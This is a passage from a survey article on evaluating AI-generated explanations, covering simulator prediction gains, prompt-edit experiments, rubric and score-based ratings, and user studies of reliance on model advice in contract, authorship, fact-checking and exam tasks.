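The explanations also helped less on some datasets than the averages suggest. NSG was 43% on diabetes records but 6% on moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, though the numbers were still equal.

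Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in roughly 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models they list. The measure doesn't account for whether the simulators would have been right without the explanation, so it probably includes some questions whose answers were hard to predict anyway.

NSG depends on the simulator even after normalization. The two strongest simulators started with higher accuracy and closed about 23% of the remaining gap, while the other three closed about a third or slightly more. A model's score can therefore be compared only with scores from the same simulators.

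### Experiments on edited prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, look for behaviour that nobody planned. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second language model flag unexpected behaviour.
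3. Have an AI agent propose causes and test them by editing the prompt, usually in 5 to 15 experiments. After each edit, it samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone. The original names had evidently caused the mistake. Unlike in word-insertion tests, the agent chooses each edit to test a particular cause, and repeated sampling shows whether the change in responses is larger than expected by chance.

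Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes, without assuming that the written explanations are correct. They turn these outcomes into claims that a given edit changes how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent had chosen to test them.

They then used 1,294 such claims about Gemma to test three tools that read a model's activations. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with the help of one tool. The score is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher estimate than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

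| What Claude Opus 4.8 could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder with feature descriptions | 0.812 |

No tool helped, and this was also true for a second target model and for simulators from OpenAI and Google. The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found that only 3 of 479 true claims explicitly stated the cause.

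Interpretability tools sometimes made predictions worse. In one case, Gemma looked up the streaming channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it had copied a default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and Claude wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

This test is stricter than checking whether a feature's description matches the texts that activate it, but it only covers cases where nobody needs a tool, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic uses such tools mainly for questions no experiment can settle, such as whether a model knew that it was concealing something. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence only.

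### Whether better prediction shows faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. To treat their results as evidence of faithfulness, they need the converse, that an explanation is faithful if it helps. But an explanation could help in at least two ways without being faithful.

An explanation could supply facts about the task. One that links chest pain during exercise to heart disease gives the simulator a fact that matters in such cases generally, and most competent models will respond to it. The remark about the Office of Western Medicine worked this way. Simulators that solve the task themselves, as in the ConSim replication, would benefit from such facts even if the model being explained had ignored them.

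An explanation could also correct a simulator's tendency to predict too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, Mayne and colleagues' simulators wrongly predicted a different one in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations, and in 12% to 20% with them. Any text that made the original answer seem well founded might have produced part of this reduction.

Replacing the model's explanation with one from another model helps separate these possibilities. If the benefit comes from task facts or from reassurance, the replacement should work about as well. Mayne and colleagues took the replacements from models in other families that had given the same answer to the original input. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of the benefit that the replacement preserved.

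| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, and the differences are statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have knowledge about themselves that an outside observer lacks, but the same table shows that about nine tenths of the benefit doesn't depend on that knowledge. The difference of 2 to 4 points is therefore a better measure of how much a model reveals about itself than the NSG of 35%.

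Hong and Roth found a wider gap when they swapped chains of thought. Llama's chains of thought raised the rate of exact predictions by 24.0 points for its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other models' answers, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over. They also conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

The shared part of the benefit could arise even if the explanations are faithful. Two models trained on similar text may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, and one model's explanation would then also be a fair description of the other. The comparison can't distinguish this from two models giving the same textbook reasons while reaching their answers in some other way.

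The remaining advantage also doesn't show that a model observes its own processing. In a LessWrong forum summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that models learn facts about their own behaviour during training. CHIVE provides some evidence against a model having special access to its own processing. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about how edits change the behaviour of one of them, and the model predicting itself did no better than the other. This result doesn't contradict the advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured in ordinary explanations, because it comes from small models giving yes-or-no predictions after special training. But it makes introspection a less likely reason for that advantage.

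An evaluator could make the comparison more informative by keeping only altered inputs on which the two models give different answers. Suppose the film-review classifier responds only to the word "acting", while a second model reads whole sentences. Both label "The acting is superb" as positive, and both might explain that the review praises the acting. But only the classifier labels "The acting is dreadful" as positive. General knowledge of film reviews would lead the simulator to predict "negative" for that input, so an explanation that still leads it to the classifier's label must contain information specific to that classifier.

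## Rating the explanation text with rubrics and quality scores

An evaluator can also judge a free-text explanation by reading it, without altering the input or running the model again. The evaluator chooses criteria, has people or language models apply them, and measures how far the raters agree. The evaluator then needs to check the scores against something that matters, such as whether the model's answer was right.

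### Yes-or-no questions about the text

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, ACL 2025) uses a rubric based on school marking schemes. The rubric has three levels, each adding to the requirements of the one before.

| Level | What the explanation must contain | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | An action, such as choosing an answer, and a reason | Grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
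| Justification | Evidence as well | Plausible evidence as well |
| Argument | Emotional appeals or qualifiers as well | A clear stance as well |

The explanation "The label is positive because the praise outweighs the complaint" is a commentary. It becomes a justification if the writer adds that the reviewer calls the acting superb.

Raters start at the lowest level and answer a yes-or-no question about each requirement. If an explanation fails any of the six quality criteria for a commentary, they label it a bad commentary and stop. An explanation with excellent evidence can therefore get a bad commentary label because of one redundant sentence. Most of the bad explanations in the study were commentaries, partly because of this rule.

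The CUBE dataset contains 26,420 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. The tasks were continuing a text sensibly, naming logical fallacies, reading comprehension and grading learners' essays. Seven people wrote 2,420 of the explanations and six language models wrote the other 24,000. Raters scored only 5,060 of them. Two experts and GPT-4o rated 920, and GPT-4o alone rated the remaining 4,140.

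The two experts' agreement was 0.86 on the level and 0.88 on the individual requirements, using a custom measure that penalises a disagreement less when the two levels are close. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues found that language models favoured the label "justification", which could inflate agreement on this measure. On a second measure, designed to correct for that, agreement with GPT-4o as a rater was 0.476. Although this was the best result among the six models they tried, the 4,140 ratings GPT-4o made alone deserve less confidence than the experts' figures suggest.

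Raters judged few explanations bad. Wordiness was a fault in 97% of the bad explanations by open language models and 99% of those by closed ones. Explanations written by people more often failed on coherence, or on grammar when the writers were language-assessment professionals.

One pair of examples shows what this criterion rewards. In a question about fallacies, someone urges Luke to eat sheep's brains because children elsewhere are starving. The explanation labeled good calls this reason subjective and invalid. The one labeled bad repeats details of the meal but identifies the argument as an appeal to emotion, so a reader who wanted to know which fallacy it was would learn more from it.

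The rubric has no criterion for whether the answer is correct, so a good rating is not a reason to accept the answer. The dataset includes explanations of wrong answers. On essay grading, the language models chose the right grade only 48% of the time and people 55%, so many of the explanations were for a wrong grade.

### Whether a reader could correct the claim

Criteria can be more specific when the explanation has a known purpose. In fact-checking, an explanation should help a reader correct a false claim, a quality that Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2025), in *FinGrAct*, from the Findings of EMNLP, call actionability. Their evaluator, GPT-4, first lists the errors in the claim and a correction for each. It then scores the explanation on three points:

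- errors found: 2 for all, 1 for some, 0 for none
- errors corrected: 2 for all, 1 for some, 0 for none
- sources: up to 1 for links that work, 0.5 for relevant content and 0.5 for content that supports the corrections

The total, out of 6, is then rescaled to a maximum of 5.

The instructions for human raters include the example claim that Earth is flat and green. The explanation to be rated is that NASA images show Earth to be huge and not green, with a link to a page about Jupiter. It earns 1 point for identifying one of the two errors and 1 point for partly correcting the claim. It also earns 1 of the 2 points for sources, because the link works but is irrelevant. The total is 3 out of 6, or 2.5 on the final scale.

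Three master's students rated four explanations for each of 203 claims. They agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement). FinGrAct's scores correlated with the students' ratings at 0.46 when GPT-4 judged the links from memory and at 0.52 when a program fetched the text of the linked pages. Two general-purpose evaluators, Prometheus and G-Eval, had correlations of 0.41 and 0.21 with the same page text. The program could not read images or pages that depend on JavaScript, so it sometimes treated a good source as unsupportive.

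The comparison favours FinGrAct because the students' instructions divided the task as FinGrAct does, into errors found, errors corrected and sources, while G-Eval received only a general definition of actionability. The correlation shows that GPT-4 can apply this marking scheme moderately well, but nobody tested whether readers of high-scoring explanations were better at correcting claims.

Eldifrawi and colleagues also looked for signs that language models overrate their own writing. G-Eval and FinGrAct, which both use GPT-4, rated 203 explanations written by GPT-4. G-Eval scored 99 of them at least two points above the students' average, and FinGrAct did so for only 17. FinGrAct's detailed criteria apparently make its ratings less generous. The experiment does not show how much self-preference contributed to the high ratings, because there is no matching count for explanations by other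 models.

### Ranking explanations of uncertainty

Ranking is easier for raters than scoring, since they only have to decide which explanation is better. Sun, Warren and colleagues used ranking in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025; published at ACL 2026) to evaluate explanations of why a model is unsure about a claim. A statement such as "I am 90% sure" doesn't show a fact-checker which pieces of evidence conflict. Their method, CLUE, finds phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, and has the model explain how these affect its certainty. A second version also steers the model's attention towards those phrases. The baseline prompt leaves the model to find the conflicts itself.

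Twelve participants ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims on helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy, consistency with the input and overall quality. Each participant ranked the explanations for ten claims, which gives 120 rankings per criterion.

| Criterion | Baseline ranked first | Either CLUE version ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 28% | 73% |
| Consistency | 29% | 72% |
| Non-redundancy | 25% | 76% |
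| Coverage | 28% | 72% |
| Overall quality | 33% | 68% |

The paper reports that participants preferred CLUE about twice as often as the baseline. But two of the three explanations for each claim came from CLUE, so participants ranking at random would put one of them first 67% of the time. With 120 random rankings, the figure would fall between about 58% and 75% in 95% of cases. Only the result for non-redundancy falls outside that range, and only slightly. The average ranks for overall quality were also close, at 1.97 for the baseline and 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE.

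Participants hardly agreed with each other. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, and 18 of the study's 20 values were below 0.16. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to individual differences. The participants may also have seen little difference between the explanations. Whatever the reason, the study is weak evidence that people prefer CLUE. A ranking also cannot show whether the top-ranked explanation was good enough to use.

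They also interpret the results as a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. The version with steered attention scored highest on an adapted word-insertion test, while participants ranked the other version slightly higher for overall quality. The difference in quality ranking is only 0.02 of a rank, which is too small to support the claim.

### Scoring explanations of images

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025; ACL 2026) scores explanations from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A blind user, for example, may receive an answer and an explanation but be unable to check either against the photo. The paper compares the scores with the correctness of the answers and then shows the scores to people.

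Their first score, Visual Fidelity, measures whether the details in the explanation match the image. GPT-4o turns the details into yes-or-no questions, and a verifier model, by default also GPT-4o, answers them by looking at the image:

Visual Fidelity = questions answered "yes" / all questions

The second score, Contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. A program hides any mention of the answer options in the explanation to limit label leakage. Another model then estimates the probability that the remaining text implies each option:

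Contrastiveness = probability for the chosen answer / sum of the probabilities for all options

In one example, the model answers "noon" when asked what time of day a photo shows. The correct answer is "afternoon". The explanation mentions a clock and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. Visual Fidelity is 0.50, partly because the detail about the shadows is wrong. The explanation implies "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72, and the other two options with probabilities near zero, so Contrastiveness is 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. This score is low because the explanation omits the time on the clock. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29.

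Scores that track correctness should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. He and colleagues compared the averages for three models on 500 questions from each of three datasets. The product was 0.30 higher for right answers on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photos, and 0.13 higher on MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. An older score for how well the explanation supports the answer was higher by 0.15 and 0.11.

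On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photos, the product's average gap was only 0.06, and it was negative for GPT-4o. The answer key caused some of this. An expert examined 20 GPT-4o answers that were marked wrong despite a Visual Fidelity above 0.9, and found 12 of them valid. One was "downtown Toronto", where the key had answers such as "tall buildings".

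### What changed when people saw the scores

In the user study, participants saw a question and the model LLaVA's answer and explanation, but not the image. They judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. LLaVA was right on half of the 100 questions, which came from A-OKVQA. Each group had 30 participants, who made 300 judgements in total. The table shows their accuracy, excluding unsure responses, and how often they accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

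| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual Fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Both scores | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that showing the scores improved accuracy by 11.1% and reduced false belief in wrong answers by 15.4%. Both figures are percentage points. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 70.2% (a relative increase of 19%), and false belief fell from 60.7% to 45.3% (a relative decrease of 25%).

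Showing people a random score reduced false belief by 10 points, apparently by making them more doubtful in general, since they also rejected more right answers and were unsure more often. Compared with this group, the product reduced false belief by only 5.4 points, but it improved accuracy by 10.3 points, so the information in the score did help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The benefit came more from the number than from closer reading of the explanation. When He and colleagues labelled the product as Visual Fidelity or Contrastiveness instead of general AI confidence, accuracy was 67.5% and 68.5%, close to the original 70.2%. Scores closer to the actual share of right answers (lower calibration error) also tended to produce better decisions.

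A simpler number, LLaVA's own probability for its answer, was better calibrated than the product on A-OKVQA, with a calibration error of 0.046 compared with 0.164. No group saw that probability. On MMMU-Pro the product was better calibrated, with an error of 0.144 compared with 0.356 for the probability, so explanation scores may be more useful on hard questions. They may also be more useful when a company does not disclose probabilities.

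A user with access to the verifier, GPT-4o, could instead use its answers, since it answered 91% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly, compared with 70% for LLaVA. However, two smaller verifiers also gave correct answers higher Visual Fidelity scores on average than incorrect ones, so the method does not depend entirely on GPT-4o.

In a follow-up, each participant judged an answer first alone, then with its explanation, and finally with a score or a description of the details that had passed or failed the check. On A-OKVQA, the change in accuracy at the last step ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 9.4. Participants were also unsure less often after that step, so the accuracies before and after it cover different sets of judgements. The follow-up did not include the product, which had done best in the main study.

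### Human explanations as a standard

Some evaluators don't use criteria and instead compare a model's explanation with a human-written one, using measures of shared words such as BLEU and ROUGE. But two good explanations may have few words in common. Yao, Sen and colleagues also questioned whether human explanations should be the standard in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (ACL 2023).

They judged human explanations by how much they helped a model answer questions. Let b be the accuracy of a model that never receives explanations, t the accuracy of one that receives them in both training and testing, and s the accuracy of one that receives them only in testing. Their score is:

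TREU = (t − b) + (s − b)

For a T5 model on the common-sense questions in ECQA, this gives (0.989 − 0.572) + (0.746 − 0.572) = 0.591. On ComVE, the score was −0.284, because explanations lowered accuracy from 0.880 to 0.527 for a model that had not trained with them. Yao and colleagues suspect that the many negations in those explanations caused this drop. Explanations from CoS-E, another common-sense dataset, scored 0.133 even though earlier researchers had considered them noisy.

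Human explanations therefore vary too much in usefulness to serve as an automatic standard. TREU is not a good replacement, though. People wrote these explanations to justify the correct answer, and an accuracy of 98.9% suggests that the model could often get the answer directly from the explanation. Such label leakage raises the score. Yao and colleagues warn that people may not judge higher-scoring explanations to be better.

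People's explanations may not describe their own reasoning. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, an ACL student workshop paper, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) examined 400 gradings that ten expert tutors made of 100 school essays. The tutors gave marks on ten criteria and cited passages as evidence. When the researchers reconstructed the grades from these records, removing the criteria changed the results substantially, but removing the cited passages had little effect. They suggest that tutors may choose passages to justify a mark they have already decided on.

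That is plausible, but the calculation cannot establish it. For each criterion, the reconstruction averages the values of the cited passages, which are all the same: the tutor's mark divided by the maximum. One tutor cited four passages for a "Characters" mark worth 0.33 of the maximum. Removing three of them would leave the average at 0.33, whether or not they influenced the tutor. The marks for the criteria add up to the grade, so removing them has to change the grade. The older psychological research that Talsania and colleagues cite is stronger support, because it found that people often cannot report accurately what drove their judgements.

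### Why a fluent invention can score well

None of these ratings requires access to the model's reasoning. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out criteria about a model's internal workings because they wanted a rubric for explanations of any kind. Visual Fidelity compares an explanation with the image, so a list of true details scores 1 even if the model used none of them. FinGrAct rewards a correct account of the claim's errors, whether or not the fact-checking model detected them.

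If the film-review classifier responds only to the word "acting", the explanation "The label is positive because the reviewer calls the acting superb, which outweighs the slow plot" is unfaithful. It would probably still count as a good justification because it is concise and coherent and cites evidence from the review.

An evaluator can test whether ratings reflect how well explanations describe the classifier by mixing in invented ones. A language model without access to the classifier writes a reason for each label, and raters score these alongside the real explanations without knowing which are which. If the invented explanations score as well as the real ones, the ratings provide no evidence about the classifier. The ratings could still help an editor choose the clearest wording, but they are a poor guide to usefulness because explanations that people rate highly do not always help them.

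## Measuring whether people decide better with explanations

The most direct test of whether explanations are useful is a decision study, which measures whether they help people make better decisions. All participants do a task with a model's help, but only some see explanations, and the evaluator compares how often each group is right.

Participants can over-rely on a model by accepting a wrong output, or under-rely on it by rejecting a correct one. An explanation could reduce under-reliance by giving a sound reason for a correct output. It could reduce over-reliance by exposing a fault, such as a reason that contradicts something the person already knows. Appropriate reliance requires avoiding both mistakes, since a person could avoid under-reliance alone by accepting every output, or over-reliance alone by rejecting every output.

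### Choosing a task, a model and a comparison group

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues drew up criteria for choosing a task and applied them to 53 English datasets that researchers use to develop and test explanations:

- Somebody would act on the model's output. CommonsenseQA fails because nobody needs a model to tell them what a waiter does at the end of a meal.
- The inputs are realistic. PubHealth fails because each claim comes with a professional fact-checker's report on that claim, which would not exist for a new one.
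- The task takes effort, or people are bad at it. An average text of 272 words or fewer, about a minute's reading, doesn't count as effort.
- Ideally, a mistake could do some harm.

Seventeen datasets met the first three criteria, which made them suitable for studying reliance. Only six of these involved more than a low risk, and two of those had quality problems. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend the other four, which cover medical trials (EvidenceInference v2), scientific claims (SciFact-Open), non-disclosure agreements (ContractNLI) and Indian court cases (ILDC).

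The model must also be good enough to be worth consulting, but not so good that it could work alone. The researchers trained Flan-T5-3B on the recommended tasks and measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. It scored 48.5 on EvidenceInference, too low to justify giving people its advice. Its average F1 on ContractNLI for claims that a contract supports or contradicts was 84.1, compared with 59.6 for an earlier model. Flan-T5-3B is a small model from 2022, so anyone repeating the study would need to check again with a current model, which may be too accurate for a dataset that was suitable then.

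The comparison group should see the model's prediction and its confidence. Otherwise, an explanation may improve decisions only by indicating the model's confidence, which a single number could do more simply. A user study of quality scores by He and colleagues showed how much a number can change people's judgements.

Participants should also give an answer before they see the explanation, so that the evaluator can compare it with their later answer. To discourage hasty acceptance of the model's prediction, the contract study used what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. It hid the prediction until participants asked for it, made them wait 30 to 70 seconds before they could ask, and kept them on each claim for at least 90 seconds.

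### Two switching rates

A simple measure of over-reliance is how often people's final answers match the model's wrong ones. But a person may have made the same mistake independently. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by having participants answer once without help and again after seeing the advice. They then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the model right

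relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the model wrong

Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. Both measures exclude cases where the person's first answer already agreed with the model, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or held the same view (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025).

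Joshi and colleagues (ACL 2023) similarly measured how often participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one after seeing the model's explanation but not its prediction. Hiding the prediction prevents people from copying it, but the explanation could still reveal it (label leakage). Joshi and colleagues also tested whether an explanation helped people with new questions that followed the same logic.

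### How accuracy can rise while people miss more errors

Suppose people judge 100 claims about contracts as true or false, first alone and then with the model's advice. The table shows how many of their final answers are right when the advice includes explanations and when it doesn't.

| First answer | Model | Claims | Right without explanations | Right with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
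| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 75 | 81 |

With explanations, people judge 6 more claims correctly. Relative AI reliance rises from 24/40 (60%) to 32/40 (80%), a gain of 8 claims, while relative self-reliance falls from 6/10 (60%) to 4/10 (40%), a loss of 2. People become less able to catch the model's errors, but accuracy still rises because switching to the model's answer would help on 40 claims and hurt on only 10.

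The same behaviour would lower accuracy if the numbers were reversed. If people were first wrong and the model right on 10 claims, and people were first right and the model wrong on 40, explanations would lead people to correct 2 more answers but change 8 more from right to wrong. They would end up with 6 fewer correct answers. A gain measured with an accurate model may therefore not carry over to a less accurate one.

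The gain also doesn't show that people learned anything from the explanations. They switched to the model's answer on 28 of the 50 disputed claims without explanations and on 38 with them. Telling them to trust the model more might have had the same effect. A useful human-AI team should do better than the person or the model alone, but a person who always followed the model would get 85 claims right, more than either group.

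Always following the model would also reduce relative self-reliance to zero, so a high rate isn't a goal in itself. Accepting everything is sensible if the model is usually right and a person cannot spot its errors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis. They propose separating how often a person follows the model from how well they can tell different cases apart. In the example, explanations changed how often people followed the model but did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

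### Checking claims against a contract

In Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues' main study, participants read a non-disclosure agreement and decided whether it supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The participants had degrees in administration and law and worked in legal roles. There were five conditions, each with 35 to 40 participants. Each participant judged up to six claims and had seven minutes per claim. Across all conditions, they made 1,108 judgements.

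Some conditions made the task more like real work by giving participants a role in a company, the option to answer "I don't know", and an invented record of their past decisions. In three conditions, participants also received feedback on each answer. The explanations either highlighted the contract's most important words or showed the three training examples that had most influenced the prediction.

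| What participants had | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | F1 points below the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 76.0% | 28.1% | 17.0 |
| The same, with role, record and "I don't know" | 77.3% | 14.3% | 18.5 |
| The same, with feedback | 84.2% | 26.9% | 10.7 |
| The same, with highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
| Influential examples instead of highlights | 86.3% | 15.4% | 10.0 |

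The effect of explanations is the difference between the third row and the last two. Both kinds of explanation slightly raised the share of right answers when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, much as in the example above. Most of the gain from the first row to the highlights came from feedback, so comparing those two rows would make the highlights look far more useful than they were.

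The fall from 26.9% to 14.8% on cases the model got wrong is less certain than it looks, because it probably amounts to only three or four judgements. Each condition had about 220 judgements, of which probably only 25 to 30 concerned such cases. The finding that people did worse than the model alone is more certain, because it holds in every condition.

This is partly because participants often didn't look at the prediction. In the first three conditions, they revealed it for only 3.3 to 3.8 of the six claims on average. A deeper difficulty, according to Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, is that people need to do enough work to judge the model's answer, but if they do much more, they no longer need the model. Explanations add reading to a task the model is supposed to make quicker.

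### Sending people only the difficult cases

Their second study tested a different division of labour, called deferral. A second model predicts which of the first model's answers are wrong and sends only those cases to people. Explanations could help the second model identify doubtful answers or help people judge the cases they receive.

The highlights didn't help the second model. The best version, a specially trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, found 30% of the first model's errors. GPT-4o found 17.5% with worked examples and 15% when it also had highlights. These percentages are consistent with a test set containing about 40 errors, so GPT-4o's two results may differ by a single error. Both models are also several generations old, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

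To test whether the explanations helped people, the researchers skipped the second model and gave 43 participants only claims that the first model had got wrong, and warned them that its answer was probably mistaken. Participants rated the explanations as slightly to moderately helpful. They said more often that the highlights had pointed them to the relevant clause than that the highlights had prompted them to reason differently. In many cases, the model had apparently found the right passage but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

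Participants' F1 was only 34.2, but some of the supposedly correct labels were doubtful. One of the researchers checked 29 judgements and changed the label in 11, which raised participants' F1 on those judgements from 34.9 to 79.4. The higher score probably overstates their performance, because the researcher changed a label only when they agreed with the participant's reasoning. Still, an evaluator who tests people on a model's errors should expect a high share of the labels to be wrong.

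Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimate that perfect deferral would bring the team's score to 92.6, compared with 78.7 for the best team in the first study, and cut the experts' work from 123 hours to 14. The estimated score is rough because it averages F1 scores, which cannot simply be averaged, and a system that finds 30% of errors is far from perfect deferral. Deferral is still attractive because it could save experts so much time.

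### Identifying the author of a text

*Who's the Author?* (Bao, Baumler and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP, 2025) uses a task in which people can't easily check the answer. Participants read a post and two other writing samples on the same topic, then decided which sample's author had also written the post. They first answered alone, then saw a prediction from Qwen2.5-14B and could change their answer. Each of the 95 participants did this ten times, and the model was wrong in five of them.

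One group saw only the prediction. Another also read an analysis of each sample's style, including features such as punctuation and tone. A third saw the post rewritten in each author's style, on the theory that the true author's version would need fewer changes. The last group saw both explanations.

| Shown with the prediction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.108 | 0.467 |
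| Style analysis | 0.142 | 0.492 |
| Rewrites | 0.125 | 0.542 |
| Both | 0.157 | 0.322 |

The two kinds of explanation did not improve overall accuracy, either alone or together. Participants became more confident in every group, whether or not the model was right. Those who saw both kinds were the most easily misled, and their accuracy fell significantly when the model was wrong. They also reported the largest drop in mental effort, so they may have treated the amount of supporting material as a reason not to check it.

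Bao and colleagues conclude that rewrites support appropriate reliance, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against showing both explanations. Each group had about 24 people, who each saw five wrong predictions, so the difference between 0.467 and 0.542 is about nine decisions out of 120 and could easily be chance.

These rates have the same names as those of Schemmer and colleagues but aren't comparable with them. Bao and colleagues' formulas divide by all the cases where the model was right, or all those where it was wrong, including cases where the person's first answer agreed with the model. In the contract example, relative AI reliance without explanations would be 24/85, or 28%, instead of 60%. Relative self-reliance would be 6/15, or 40%. By these formulas, a group that was better at recognising authors would score higher on self-reliance even if it resisted bad advice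 no better than other groups.

### Checking facts with the evidence on screen

In *Show me the evidence*, a paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied fact-checking with 208 participants. Each participant saw eight claims, each claim with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could click to open. The model was wrong on half the claims.

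The first group read explanations of the verdict. The second read explanations of the model's uncertainty from CLUE, the method that participants in an earlier study had ranked against a simple prompt. The third read a sentence that only restated the verdict and the certainty.

In a pilot, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, but people read the evidence and paid little attention to the model. The main study therefore asked whether they would use the model's verdict or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. This measures reliance, but not whether people judged the claim correctly. Choosing more research when the verdict was correct takes extra time but doesn't necessarily lead to a mistake.

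| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

The last column, which shows how well people told correct verdicts from wrong ones, hardly varies. Explanations had no significant effect on how participants used the verdicts, but participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the restated verdict.

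Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and only three people never opened a document. In the group without explanations, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Explanations apparently saved people some reading without making them noticeably better or worse at spotting errors. That could be a benefit, but the study wasn't designed to measure it.

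Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. By design, high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be correct, so favoring them could not help participants. Showing a model's confidence is a fair baseline only if that confidence is related to accuracy.

### Judging answers from reasoning traces

Many models now show their chain of thought, or a summary of it, beside the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, developed a protocol to test how this affects people who can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates, who should be able to follow an explanation in physics, chemistry or mathematics, and showed them DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether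 eight answers, four right and four wrong, were correct, and earned a bonus of $0.25 for each correct judgement.

There were five conditions with 25 people each. In the last column, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
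| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

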